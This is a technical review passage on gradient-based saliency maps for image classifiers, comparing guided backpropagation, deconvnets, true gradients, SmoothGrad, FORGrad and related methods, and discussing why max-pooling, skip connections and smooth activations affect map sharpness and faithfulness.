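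- **Reused modules.** Some models create one module and call it at several points. Captum advises against this for DeepLIFT, a related attribution method. When someone requests a map for a unit in a reused layer, Captum generally uses the last time the layer ran, which may not be the intended one.
- **Compiled models.** Models that PyTorch has converted with its JIT compiler don't support hooks, so Captum can't apply guided backpropagation to them.

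Captum always warns that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations, even if the model contains no ReLU modules, so the warning doesn't confirm that the override took effect. A better check is to compare the guided backpropagation map with the true gradient for the same image. In a deep ReLU network, some active units will almost certainly receive negative signals, so identical maps suggest that the override failed.

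A correct implementation of guided backpropagation can change every ReLU or only those in the convolutional layers. The CLEVR-XAI evaluation tried both. The two variants can produce different maps for a network such as VGG-16, which also has ReLUs between its fully connected layers, so a study needs to report which variant it used.

A model can also contain parts that the rule doesn't affect. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) applied guided backpropagation to models that answer questions about images. The part that processed the question had no ReLUs, so the word scores were true gradients, while the pixel scores were not. Comparing the importance of a word with that of an image region would mean comparing two different quantities.

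### Skip connections

The rule carries over to residual networks, or ResNets, but a negative signal can sometimes bypass it. A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, y = x + G(x). In the backward pass, the true gradient at the block's input is

r = g + Jᵀg,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of G. As *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) explains, the first term passes through the skip connection unmodified, and the gradient for the whole network is a sum over all the paths through its blocks. Guided backpropagation changes only the second term, because the ReLUs are inside G. It also loses the simple sum over paths, since it removes negative totals at each ReLU along the way.

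If a block computes y = x + ReLU(x) for a single positive number x, and the gradient at its output is −2, the true gradient at its input is −4, with −2 from each branch. The guided rule sets the ReLU branch's −2 to zero, but the skip connection still passes the other −2 to the layer below.

In the original ResNet design, another ReLU follows each addition. It sets the −2 to zero before the signal reaches either branch, so the whole block passes nothing. In later designs that have ReLUs only inside the branches, negative signals can travel down the skip connections through many blocks, so the same rule removes much less.

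Researchers began applying guided backpropagation to residual networks soon after these networks were introduced. *Visualizing Residual Networks* (2017) applied it to units after each block, showed the maps beside the nine images that activated each unit most, and concluded that successive blocks of the same size refine and sharpen the same features. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) computed guided maps for four networks from photographs of a wombat and a space shuttle. The features looked more sharply focused in the more accurate networks. ImageNet error ranged from 41.8% for AlexNet to 23.4% for ResNet-101. However, sharpness was judged by eye from only these two photographs, and the networks also differ in depth, filter size and the use of skip connections.

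On a 34-layer ResNet, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) found the guided map only slightly sharper than the true gradient map. The example doesn't show whether skip connections were why the improvement was small.

### Leaky ReLU

The guided rule depends on the ReLU's slope being either 0 or 1, which is not true of many other activations. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero, so no unit is completely off. With a factor of 0.1, the true gradient for the four units in the table is (1, 0.4, −2, −0.3).

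There are two ways to extend the guided rule to this case. Removing only the negative values gives (1, 0.4, 0, 0). Also blocking every unit with a negative input gives (1, 0, 0, 0), but this ignores a connection that exists in the network. Springenberg and colleagues used leaky ReLUs in their largest CIFAR-10 network because they sped up training, but the ImageNet network they visualized had ordinary ReLUs.

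The interpretation also becomes less clear when activations can be negative. Joshi and Guerzhoy note that we can describe features as activated or depressed only because a ReLU's output is either positive or zero.

### GELU and SiLU

Many current networks use smooth activations instead of ReLUs. GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, as do vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) replaced ReLU with GELU in a convolutional network, and accuracy stayed at 80.6%. It also reduced the activations to one per block, which leaves few places to apply a rule like guided backpropagation's.

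GELU and SiLU both fall before they rise. According to *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025), GELU reaches its lowest value, about −0.17, near z = −0.75, and SiLU reaches its lowest, about −0.28, near z = −1.28. Below those points the slope is negative, so multiplying by it reverses the sign of the top gradient. The result for GELU therefore depends on whether one removes negative values before or after multiplying by the slope, while for a ReLU the order makes no difference. The table shows the results of several possible rules for the earlier inputs, (2, −1, 3, −2), and top gradients, (1, 4, −2, −3).

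| Rule for GELU | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 1.09 | −0.33 | −2.02 | 0.26 |
| Remove negatives after multiplying by the slope | 1.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Remove negatives before multiplying by the slope | 1.09 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat GELU as a ReLU in the backward pass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing negative values after the multiplication lets a signal through at unit D, where the input and the top gradient are both negative and either would be enough for the original rule to block it. Removing them before the multiplication sends a negative signal down from unit B. Treating GELU as a ReLU restores the original pattern but replaces GELU's actual slopes with ReLU's. None of these is exactly equivalent to guided backpropagation, so a reader can't know from the name alone what was computed for such a network.

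Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* note that people generally use guided backpropagation on convolutional networks, although it can be applied to others. Captum's code changes the gradient only at ReLU modules, so on a vision transformer whose activations are all GELUs, it would return the true gradient.

### Changing the gates in other ways

A ReLU's derivative is both its slope and its gate, the number by which it multiplies its input. One way to handle smooth activations is to treat the slope and the gate separately, since they can differ. In SiLU at z = 1, the gate is σ(1), about 0.73, while the slope is about 0.93 because the gate also increases with z. Multiplying a ReLU's gradient by its input always gives back its output. *LibraGrad* (2024), which aims to improve attributions for vision transformers, uses SiLU as an example where this fails.

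Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, send the signal back through the gates instead of the slopes. For GELU they multiply the top gradient by Φ(z), and for SiLU by σ(z). These gates are always positive, so the activation never reverses the sign of a signal. For a ReLU the gate and the slope are the same, so this change alone would give the true gradient. They therefore also soften the ReLU's gate, in the backward pass only:

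r = Φ(z/τ) · g,

where a larger τ makes the transition from closed to open more gradual. The forward pass, and with it the network's prediction, stays the same. They call the result a soft pullback.

With their setting of τ = 0.6, the four units give about (1.00, 0.19, −2.00, −0.001). Unit B, which was inactive but fairly close to its threshold, now contributes a little, and unit C keeps its negative signal. Like guided backpropagation, the method changes only the backward pass. However, it lets more signal through than the true gradient does, while guided backpropagation lets through less.

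The gate is softened because a tiny change to the image can switch a ReLU on or off, which adds or removes a whole component of the map. If the ReLU's input is normally distributed with mean z and standard deviation τ, the ReLU is active with probability Φ(z/τ). The soft gate is therefore an average over similar images, though this argument assumes that units vary independently, which is doubtful in a real network.

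Satkiewicz and colleagues treat max-pooling in a similar way. They divide the signal among the cells of the window in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the cell's value and τ = 0.3, instead of sending all of it to the position of the maximum. In a window holding 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, the switch would send the whole signal to the 3, while the soft rule sends about 58% to the 3 and 42% to the 2.9. When the largest value is well above the others, the two rules give almost the same result.

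In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the true gradient with a soft pullback reduced infidelity from 83.3 to 6.0 on a ResNet-50, from 100.1 to 16.3 on a VGG network and from 8.9 to 6.3 on PVT, a vision transformer. Infidelity is the squared error in using the map to predict how the score changes after a disturbance to the image, so lower is better. On mosaics made from several photographs, the soft-pullback maps also concentrated more on the parts that showed the chosen class.

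The gains were less consistent on the transformer, PVT. Across several ways of using the maps, pullbacks did better in 33 of 40 comparisons on the two convolutional networks and in 13 of 20 on PVT. Satkiewicz and colleagues compared their maps with true gradients, smoothed gradients and three other attribution methods, but not with guided backpropagation. Their results show that changing only the backward gates can improve a map on numerical tests, but not whether this works better than removing negative signals.

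## Which part of the backward pass makes the picture sharp?

The backward ReLU does most to sharpen a guided backpropagation picture. The forward mask does less, and the max-pooling switches add only a little. Mahendran and Vedaldi ranked the three by comparing backward passes built with every combination of them. They also found that the sharper pictures revealed little about the chosen neuron and were no better for separating objects from their backgrounds.

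### A framework for reversed layers

In the forward pass, a layer turns an input x into an output y. Mahendran and Vedaldi let each layer also store a record r of that step. The reversed layer takes the signal from above, ŷ, together with the record, and returns a signal x̂ of the same shape as x:

forward: x → (y, r)

reversed: (ŷ, r) → x̂

If r were a complete copy of x, the reversed layer could return it, and the picture would be the original photograph. In the interesting cases, r is much smaller, and Mahendran and Vedaldi call it bottleneck information. Convolutions and fully connected layers need no record, because their derivatives are the same for every input. A ReLU stores its forward mask and a max-pooling layer stores its switches, neither of which contains the strength of any activation.

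For a given network, the finished picture depends on only two things: the chosen neuron and the records from one photograph.

### Eight backward passes

Mahendran and Vedaldi reversed max-pooling in two ways, either using the switches or placing each value at the centre of its window. They reversed the ReLU in four ways, with or without the forward mask and with or without the backward ReLU. This gives eight combinations, three of which already had names:

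| Pooling | Forward mask and backward ReLU | Backward ReLU only | Forward mask only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | Guided backpropagation (their DeSaliNet) | Deconvnet | True gradient (their SaliNet) | No name |
| Centre of window | No name | No name | No name | No name |

"Neither" means that the ReLU hands down every value unchanged.

They ran all eight on a photograph of a trilobite and visualized the most active neuron in the last pooling layer. They identify the network as AlexNet (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) in the text but as VGG-16 in the caption. In *Self-Supervised Learning Using Motion and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mahendran (2018) repeats the comparison with two more photographs and identifies the network as VGG-16 in both the text and the caption.

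The trilobite's edges appeared only with the backward ReLU. Adding it to the true gradient, which gives guided backpropagation, turned a fuzzy map into a picture with clear structure. Guided backpropagation was also considerably sharper than the deconvnet, which lacks the forward mask. Switches made the results only slightly clearer than centre unpooling. Even with centre unpooling, combining the forward mask and the backward ReLU gave a crisper picture than the deconvnet, which uses switches.

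The backward ReLU can't produce the edges alone. With centre unpooling and no forward mask, the backward pass produces the same picture of a given neuron for every photograph, as a deconvnet does on a network without pooling. So the positions of the edges have to come from the forward mask or the max-pooling switches.

Mahendran and Vedaldi judged sharpness by eye on a few photographs, but their ranking agrees with the finding of Springenberg and colleagues that guided backpropagation works without switches. The mathematical analysis in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* also identifies the backward ReLU as a main cause of crisp pictures, along with the small filters of convolutional networks.

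The gap between guided backpropagation and the deconvnet was widest for deep layers and deep networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi also got less sharp deconvnet pictures than Zeiler and Fergus had published. They suspected that Zeiler and Fergus's modified version of AlexNet caused the difference, but could not obtain a copy to check.

### Why removing negative signals restores edges

Mahendran and Vedaldi explain the effect of the backward ReLU in terms of polarity, the sign of a signal. A ReLU's output is never negative, so a filter is either active or inactive. In the backward pass, a positive signal adds the filter's pattern to the picture, and a negative signal adds it with light and dark reversed.

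Suppose a 3×3 filter with three identical rows detects vertical edges that are bright on the left. It is active at three vertically adjacent cells along an object's outline, where the gradients arriving from the layer above are 2, −5 and 3. The backward pass adds three overlapping copies of the filter, each multiplied by its gradient. All three overlap in the middle row, where their strengths sum to 2 − 5 + 3 = 0, so the true gradient has a gap in the outline there. The backward ReLU removes the −5, which leaves an edge of strength 5 in that row, bright on the left as in the photograph.

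However, the −5 in the example was part of the true derivative, so producing the continuous outline means discarding a real influence on the chosen neuron.

### Switches hold more information than masks

In their inversion experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the switches hold a lot of information about the photograph, despite their small visual effect. They trained decoders, networks that rebuild a photograph from a classifier's output, and gave them the switches, the forward masks or both. They measured the error in the rebuilt pixels on validation images.

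The error was 36% lower with switches alone than with masks alone, and using both made it 15% lower than with switches alone.

This doesn't contradict the visual ranking, because the two experiments use the records differently. As Mahendran explains, the decoders had the same structure as the backward passes, but their filters were trained to minimise the reconstruction error:

E(r) = min over W of ‖D(φ(x), r(x); W) − x‖²,

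where x is the photograph, φ(x) the classifier's output, r(x) the record and D a decoder with weights W. A decoder can therefore learn whatever filters make the best use of the switches, and it starts from the classifier's whole output. A saliency map has to use the classifier's own filters and starts from a single neuron. The inversion error measures how much a trained network can recover from a record, while the eight pictures show how much of it is visible without such training.

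The two experiments also measure different qualities. The inversion error measures mistakes in colour and brightness anywhere in the photograph, while a picture can look sharp just because its edges are clean. The backward ReLU had the largest visual effect, but it isn't a record, so comparing records can't show its importance.

*Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* (Zhang, Lee and Lee, 2016) reports a similarly large benefit from switches. The paper's decoders for VGG-16 produced blurry images from the higher layers when they unpooled to fixed positions, but recovered the shapes of objects when they used the switches. For AlexNet, decoders with switches rebuilt photographs almost perfectly from any layer, even from the 1,000 class scores.

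Zhang and colleagues concluded that AlexNet's features preserve nearly all the information in a photograph except the positions that pooling removes. But AlexNet's three pooling layers have roughly 120,000 switches in total, so much of the photograph rebuilt from class scores may have come from the switches rather than the scores. Testing a decoder that received the switches but no scores would help separate their contributions.

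### Changing the neuron barely changes the picture

If a picture characterises a neuron, choosing a different neuron should change it. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet with a photograph of a house. They kept the switches and masks fixed and started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the true gradient each produced nearly the same picture from all three starting points, especially when the backward pass started at the final layer of class scores.

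They conclude that the recorded masks and switches determine most of the picture. This weakens the usual procedure for studying hidden neurons, in which researchers choose a photograph that is already typical of what the neuron responds to, so a picture that mostly reflects the photograph will look like a good description of the neuron. Feature visualisation that starts from noise avoids this problem because its masks and switches don't come from a selected photograph and change as the image changes.

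The area a picture covers can be misleading too. For a neuron in the last pooling layer, the picture covers only part of the photograph, as if the neuron were responding to an object there. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this area depends on the network's architecture. The picture covered a similar area even when they used random filters in the backward pass and no records.

The true gradient and guided backpropagation emphasised foreground objects, such as people's faces, whichever neuron they started from, whereas the deconvnet's response was nearly uniform across the photograph. Since all three use switches but only the deconvnet lacks the forward mask, Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the emphasis on the foreground to the mask. In their view, these maps highlight whatever object the network detected in the forward pass, and a user can't select a different object by choosing a different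 class neuron.

Later work supports this conclusion for guided backpropagation but not for the true gradient. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compared the maps for VGG-16's most and least likely classes in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The two guided maps had a correlation close to 1 at every layer tested, even though the least likely class was presumably absent from the photograph. Maps made by summing the signed true gradients over the channels were negatively correlated, so they did depend on the class. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* also reports that the true gradient changes greatly with the chosen logit.

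These results fit Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures if the individual values in a true gradient change while the speckle stays on the same object, since a viewer could easily miss that change. Maps can also be insensitive to the class without altered ReLUs. *CASE* (2025) found that many methods that build maps from a network's activations produce nearly identical maps for different classes.

### The comparison with phase

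Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the records to phase in a Fourier transform. The transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which sets the positions of its crests). Replacing all the amplitudes with random values but keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image recognisable.

Switches and masks record where filters responded but not how strongly, just as a wave's phase gives its position but not its amplitude. For a wave of frequency ω, changing the phase by Δθ moves it by −Δθ/ω, much as changing a switch moves a value within its pooling window. A phase change of π reverses the wave's sign, so its light bands become dark. The backward ReLU prevents the corresponding reversal in a saliency map.

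To illustrate the comparison, they started guided backpropagation and the deconvnet from random positive values while keeping the records of a real photograph. The results still showed the photograph's structure and looked similar to the image with random Fourier amplitudes. The analogy helps explain why changing the neuron has so little effect, but it is loose because, unlike phase and amplitude together, a neuron and its records do not determine an image exactly.

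### Sharper maps did not segment objects better

Mahendran and Vedaldi also tested whether the maps could separate a foreground object from its background. They used 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned, so the test partly measured whether the maps could find unfamiliar kinds of object.

For each photograph, they computed the map for the highest-scoring class and took the largest magnitude among the three colour channels. They passed the map to GrabCut, a segmentation program that refines a rough guess of the object's location. They scored the result by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true objects divided by the area they cover together. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurred blob for every photograph.

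| Map given to GrabCut | IoU with AlexNet | IoU with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 57.07% | 56.33% |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57% | 56.25% |
| Deconvnet | 48.26% | 48.16% |
| Fixed blob (no network) | 46.27% | 46.27% |

Guided backpropagation produced much sharper maps than the true gradient but scored slightly worse on AlexNet and practically the same on VGG-16. The deconvnet scored barely higher than the blob on IoU and lower on the share of pixels labelled correctly, with 75.85% on AlexNet against the blob's 78.97%.

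The true gradient scored close to the 57.3% of an earlier method by Guillaumin and colleagues, which had used bounding boxes for 60,000 training images. This was partly due to GrabCut, which made even the fixed blob fairly competitive. GrabCut may also have put guided backpropagation at a disadvantage. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that GrabCut works better with diffuse maps, because a map concentrated on an object's boundary can leave holes in the middle.

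The pointing game avoids this complication because it doesn't need a segmentation program. It checks only whether the highest point of a map falls on an object of the chosen class. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi ran it on 4,952 photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). On VGG-16, the true gradient scored 76.3%, guided backpropagation 75.9% and the deconvnet 67.5%, the same pattern as in the segmentation test. Always pointing at the centre of the photograph scored 69.6%.

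On a ResNet-50, however, guided backpropagation scored 77.2% and the true gradient 72.3%. The gap was wider on COCO, a dataset with smaller objects, where the same network gave 42.1% and 35.0%. Guided backpropagation can therefore locate objects better than the true gradient on some networks, but when a photograph contains only one prominent object, a map can score well without distinguishing between classes.

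## Does max-pooling make true gradients noisy, and can the noise be removed?

Max-pooling and strided convolutions both add fine, speckled variation to the true gradient. Several methods remove much of this variation by averaging the gradient, filtering it or changing the backward pass. But the variation is part of the true gradient, so removing it changes what the map measures. Test results differ on how much better the cleaner maps explain a decision.

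### How pooling produces a checkerboard

Suppose the top gradient at a 2×2 max-pooling layer is 1 everywhere and every switch points to the top-left cell of its window. The layer then passes back a regular grid of ones separated by zeros. Counting rows m and columns n from zero, one can write it as the sum of four patterns:

v(m, n) = ¼ · [1 + (−1)ᵐ + (−1)ⁿ + (−1)ᵐ⁺ⁿ].

The first term is a constant ¼, which is what average pooling would pass back. The other three alternate between ¼ and −¼, one by row, one by column and one in a checkerboard. Max-pooling therefore passes back the same smooth signal as average pooling, plus three equally strong patterns with the highest spatial frequency a grid allows.

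In a real photograph, the switches point to different cells in different windows, which breaks up the regular grid. If all four cells are equally likely, departures from the smooth signal still make up three quarters of the sum of squares. This variation is mostly at high frequencies because each window receives the same total.

The convolution below the pooling layer fills the gaps unevenly. A 3×3 filter of ones turns the regular grid into a repeating 2×2 pattern with rows (1 2) and (2 4), since the filter covers one, two or four nonzero entries depending on its position. After average pooling, the same filter would give 9/4 everywhere. The next pooling layer down then adds more gaps.

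Strided convolutions leave similar patterns. Odena and colleagues described checkerboard noise from these layers in 2016, and Olah and colleagues described the noise these layers add to gradients in 2017. In the extreme case, a 1×1 convolution with a stride of two reads only a quarter of its input positions, so the other three quarters get no gradient from it. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reports that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such layers. In an untrained ResNet-34, they introduced noise when gradient descent reconstructed a photograph from a hidden layer.

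*Smooth Deep Saliency*, by Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), gives a small example with a 2×2 filter whose rows are (1 1) and (1 −1). With a stride of two, each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is the filter repeated across the image, with −1 at one pixel in each 2×2 block. These positions are the same for every photograph, unlike the pattern from max-pooling, which depends on the photograph's switches.

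### Measuring the high frequencies

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) measured this fine detail with a Fourier transform. They averaged the amplitudes at each frequency over 1,000 images and all directions, then fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. The less steeply the line falls, the more fine detail the maps contain. Maps from gradient methods had more high-frequency power than maps from black-box methods, which change the image and record the effect on the output without using the network's internals.

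They then tracked the gradient of a ResNet-50 from the class score down to the pixels. The slope jumped at each max-pooling layer between blocks and stayed fairly level within the blocks. An untrained ResNet-50 had a similar profile, so the jumps come from the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the gradient's high-frequency power but did not eliminate it.

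The ResNet-50 comparison can't isolate the effect of max-pooling, because the modified network also had average pooling in place of its strided convolutions. VGG-16 is a cleaner test, since its convolutions all have a stride of one. The high-frequency power also jumped at each max-pooling layer in VGG-16, and the convolutions that followed in the backward pass smoothed the gradient again. Average pooling left less high-frequency power than the convolutions did.

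The stride of the pooling layers also affects the noise. Setting the stride of VGG-16's max-pooling layers to one, so that they no longer shrank the feature maps, reduced the high-frequency power they added. Increasing the stride from two to four made little difference. Some of the noise therefore comes from selecting a maximum and shrinking the map together, not from the selection alone.

### Is the fine detail uninformative?

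High-frequency power is a problem only if it contains no useful information. To test whether it does, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient in a first-order Taylor expansion to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. They compared the prediction error of the full gradient with that of versions without the high frequencies. The filtered versions did almost as well as the full gradient and much better than zeros, random noise or a shuffled gradient. On two other networks, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, randomly placed smooth blobs gave at least twice the error of the most heavily filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

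This conclusion depends on how the image changes. The gradient is the sum of a coarse part and a fine part, g, and filtering removes g. A smooth change to the image has no overlap with g, so removing g doesn't affect the predicted change in the output. But adding t·g to the pixels, for small t, changes the output by about t‖g‖², while the filtered gradient predicts no change. The network is therefore sensitive to such fine patterns. Whether a saliency map should show them depends on whether the viewer cares about all small changes or only those that resemble ordinary differences between photographs.

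### Other sources of speckle

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* attributes the noise to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if some path from it to the output runs through active units. If background features activate as readily as object features, the background gets a gradient too, even if it hardly matters to the decision.

To test this, the researchers covered the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10 patch of random pixels. The patch was irrelevant to the class, and the network's accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 73.1%, yet the true gradient was non-zero inside the patch. They also switched off hidden activations in 100 images. Removing object features reduced the correct class's lead more than removing background features did. However, the filters seemed, by eye, to retain both kinds of feature about equally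 often.

The patch result is weaker evidence of noise than it looks. The experiment that measured how much of each map fell inside the patch used the same patch in every training image. Training therefore didn't penalize sensitivity to changes in that corner, and a gradient there may correctly reflect the network's sensitivity. The network also had two max-pooling layers, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. They are compatible, because active ReLUs determine which regions can receive a gradient and pooling affects how unevenly it is distributed within them.

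Differentiation itself is another cause of the noise. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that the gradient acts as a high-pass filter, amplifying high frequencies. If the output contains a ripple A · sin(2πωx) as a pixel's value x changes, its derivative contains a ripple of height 2πωA. A ripple of height 0.01 and frequency 100 therefore affects the derivative as much as one of height 1 and frequency 1, although it barely affects the output.

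These frequencies describe how quickly the output varies with a pixel's value, while those of Muzellec and colleagues describe patterns across the image. The analysis therefore doesn't predict a checkerboard, but it does explain why neighbouring pixels can have very different gradients even where the output is nearly the same. Max-pooling adds to this problem because the output has a kink wherever two cells in a window tie for the maximum.

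When cells tie, a tiny change to the image can also move the gradient from one cell to another. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, studied this kind of displacement in a weather model for France. They computed the gradient of forecast rain around Paris with respect to high-altitude wind, then added noise to the wind data. At noise levels that worsened the forecast by less than 1%, the gradient map's centre of mass moved by an average of 10 to 15 km, or four to six cells of the model's grid. For forecasts five steps ahead, the map's highest point moved by as much as 115 km.

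Max-pooling is one possible cause of the displacement, but noise can also activate ReLUs that would otherwise be off and change the model's attention weights. The experiment measured the combined effect in one model, so it doesn't show how much pooling contributes.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a photograph:

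1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels.
2. Compute the true gradient for the noisy copy.
3. Repeat with new noise, N times in all, and average the gradients.

In symbols,

G(x) = (1/N) · Σ ∇S(x + εᵢ), summed over i from 1 to N.

As N grows, SmoothGrad's result approaches the exact gradient of the average score over all noisy copies. This average is a smoother function than the network's own score.

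Averaging over noisy copies spreads out the gradient that max-pooling would otherwise send to a single cell. If the noise reaching each cell in the earlier window of 3, 2.9, 0 and 0 is independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 2.9 overtakes the 3 in about 44% of the copies. If the top gradient stays the same, the averaged map gives about 56% of it to the 3 and 44% to the 2.9. This is close to the split from the soft pooling rule of Satkiewicz and colleagues.

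The choice of σ affects what the map shows. Mehrpanah and colleagues find that the noise acts as a low-pass filter, which counteracts the gradient's amplification of high frequencies. Together they form a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range. For a version of SmoothGrad that averages the squared gradients, the weight on frequency ω is

ω² · exp(−8π²σ²ω²),

which is largest at ω ≈ 0.11/σ. Doubling the noise thus halves the frequency that the map emphasises most. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that maps made with different values of σ can contradict each other. They propose either choosing σ by a fixed criterion or combining maps from several noise levels, so that users don't simply pick the map that looks right.

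Averaging the maps pixel by pixel also spreads out any feature that the noise moves from place to place. Essafouri and colleagues instead treat each map as a distribution of mass and look for the distribution that requires the least total movement of mass to match all of them. This made their maps much more stable under small changes to the input but improved accuracy only slightly. In their test of whether the highlighted areas mattered to forecasts five steps ahead, their method scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad scored 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.016.

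### Filtering the gradient

FORGrad, a method by Muzellec and colleagues, removes the high frequencies directly. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, deletes everything above a cut-off frequency and transforms the result back. The filtered gradient can replace the ordinary one in any method that uses gradients, including guided backpropagation, where they filter the altered gradient.

They chose a cut-off for each combination of network and method by its faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet validation images. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph in order of their scores in the map, highest first, and tracks how the class probability falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The faithfulness score is the average probability during insertion minus the average during deletion, so higher is better.

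For the gradient multiplied by the image, FORGrad's best cut-off on a ResNet-50 was 10 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest pattern that remains repeats about every 22 pixels. FORGrad therefore produces soft patches, unlike the thin outlines of guided backpropagation.

The next table gives the scores on another 1,280 ImageNet images. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. SquareGrad and VarGrad are variants of SmoothGrad that take the mean square and the variance, respectively, of the noisy gradients. RISE is a black-box method that hides many random combinations of regions.

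| Method (ResNet-50) | Faithfulness without filter | Faithfulness with FORGrad | Seconds per 100 images, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Gradient × image | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 8.25 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 42.1 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 |
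| RISE | 0.41 | n/a | 626 |

The filter helped the true gradient and SmoothGrad most. It didn't help SquareGrad and slightly lowered VarGrad's score. No filtered method scored as high as RISE, but RISE took about 800 times as long as the plain true gradient. Guided backpropagation gained less than the true gradient, but even without the filter it scored higher than the filtered true gradient, so removing high frequencies doesn't close the gap between the two on this measure.

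### Does the score simply reward smooth maps?

Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the score they then reported. Because they fitted only one number and tested it on different images, ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the gains. A bias in the score itself would be a more serious problem, because testing on new images would not remove it.

They checked for such a bias with random maps. A smooth blob at a random position scored −0.018, and the same pixels scattered over the image scored 0.041, against 0.189 for the true gradient in this test. Smoothness alone therefore did not raise the score. It could still help a filtered gradient, which is also roughly in the right place, because covering one connected part of an object may disrupt a classifier more than covering the same number of scattered pixels. A blob at the centre of each photograph, where the object often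 is, would have been a stricter control.

They also replaced the removed pixels with random noise instead of a constant value. The true gradient still improved, from 0.17 to 0.28, and guided backpropagation from 0.28 to 0.32. SmoothGrad improved from 0.18 to 0.21, a smaller gain than with the constant value.

Other measures gave mixed results. μFidelity removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the class score matches the total that the map assigns to them. The filter changed it from 0.40 to 0.39 for the true gradient and left it at 0.45 for guided backpropagation. Muzellec and colleagues argue that μFidelity favours high frequencies, since their scattered random maps scored 0.31 and their smooth ones only 0.14. That may explain why μFidelity did not improve, but it still means that this measure doesn't support the gain in faithfulness. The filter did make the maps more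 stable when noise was added to the image, as one would expect from smoothing.

The gains were also smaller on newer architectures. On ConvNeXt, faithfulness rose from −0.01 to 0.06 for the true gradient but fell from 0.11 to 0.07 for Integrated Gradients. On a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling, the true gradient's faithfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.10. This fits the view that the filter mainly repairs damage from downsampling layers.

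### Later evidence on FORGrad

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports smaller improvements on 1,000 ImageNet images. FORGrad raised the true gradient's score from 0.294 to 0.308 and Integrated Gradients' score from 0.374 to 0.407. The paper's own method, Ra-NEM, scored 0.607. It trains a separate network to produce maps that do well on insertion and deletion, so its high score shows how much optimizing directly for the measure can raise the score.

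The size of FORGrad's effect in this comparison is uncertain because the paper presents the scores as ResNet-50 results, but the unfiltered scores are identical to its averages over four networks. The paper reports a true-gradient score of 0.396 for the ResNet-50 alone. If the filtered score of 0.308 is also for the ResNet-50, the filter made the map considerably worse. If it is an average, the small gain is averaged over networks that include a vision transformer, where the filter has less to remove.

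In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) object that FORGrad uses the same cut-off for every image and can only suppress high frequencies. Their method perturbs the low and high frequencies of the photograph separately and lets the user adjust the balance. For two of the five networks they tested, Inception-v3 and MaxViT-T, insertion scores were best when the high frequencies had more weight. No single balance was best for more than 26% of the images on any network.

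This is indirect evidence against a fixed cut-off. Yavari and colleagues varied the frequencies in the photographs, not those in the gradient, and a network that relies on fine texture could still have a noisy gradient. They also didn't include FORGrad in their comparison. Their results are a reason to test a cut-off chosen for each image, but don't show that it would work better.

### Blocking weak signals

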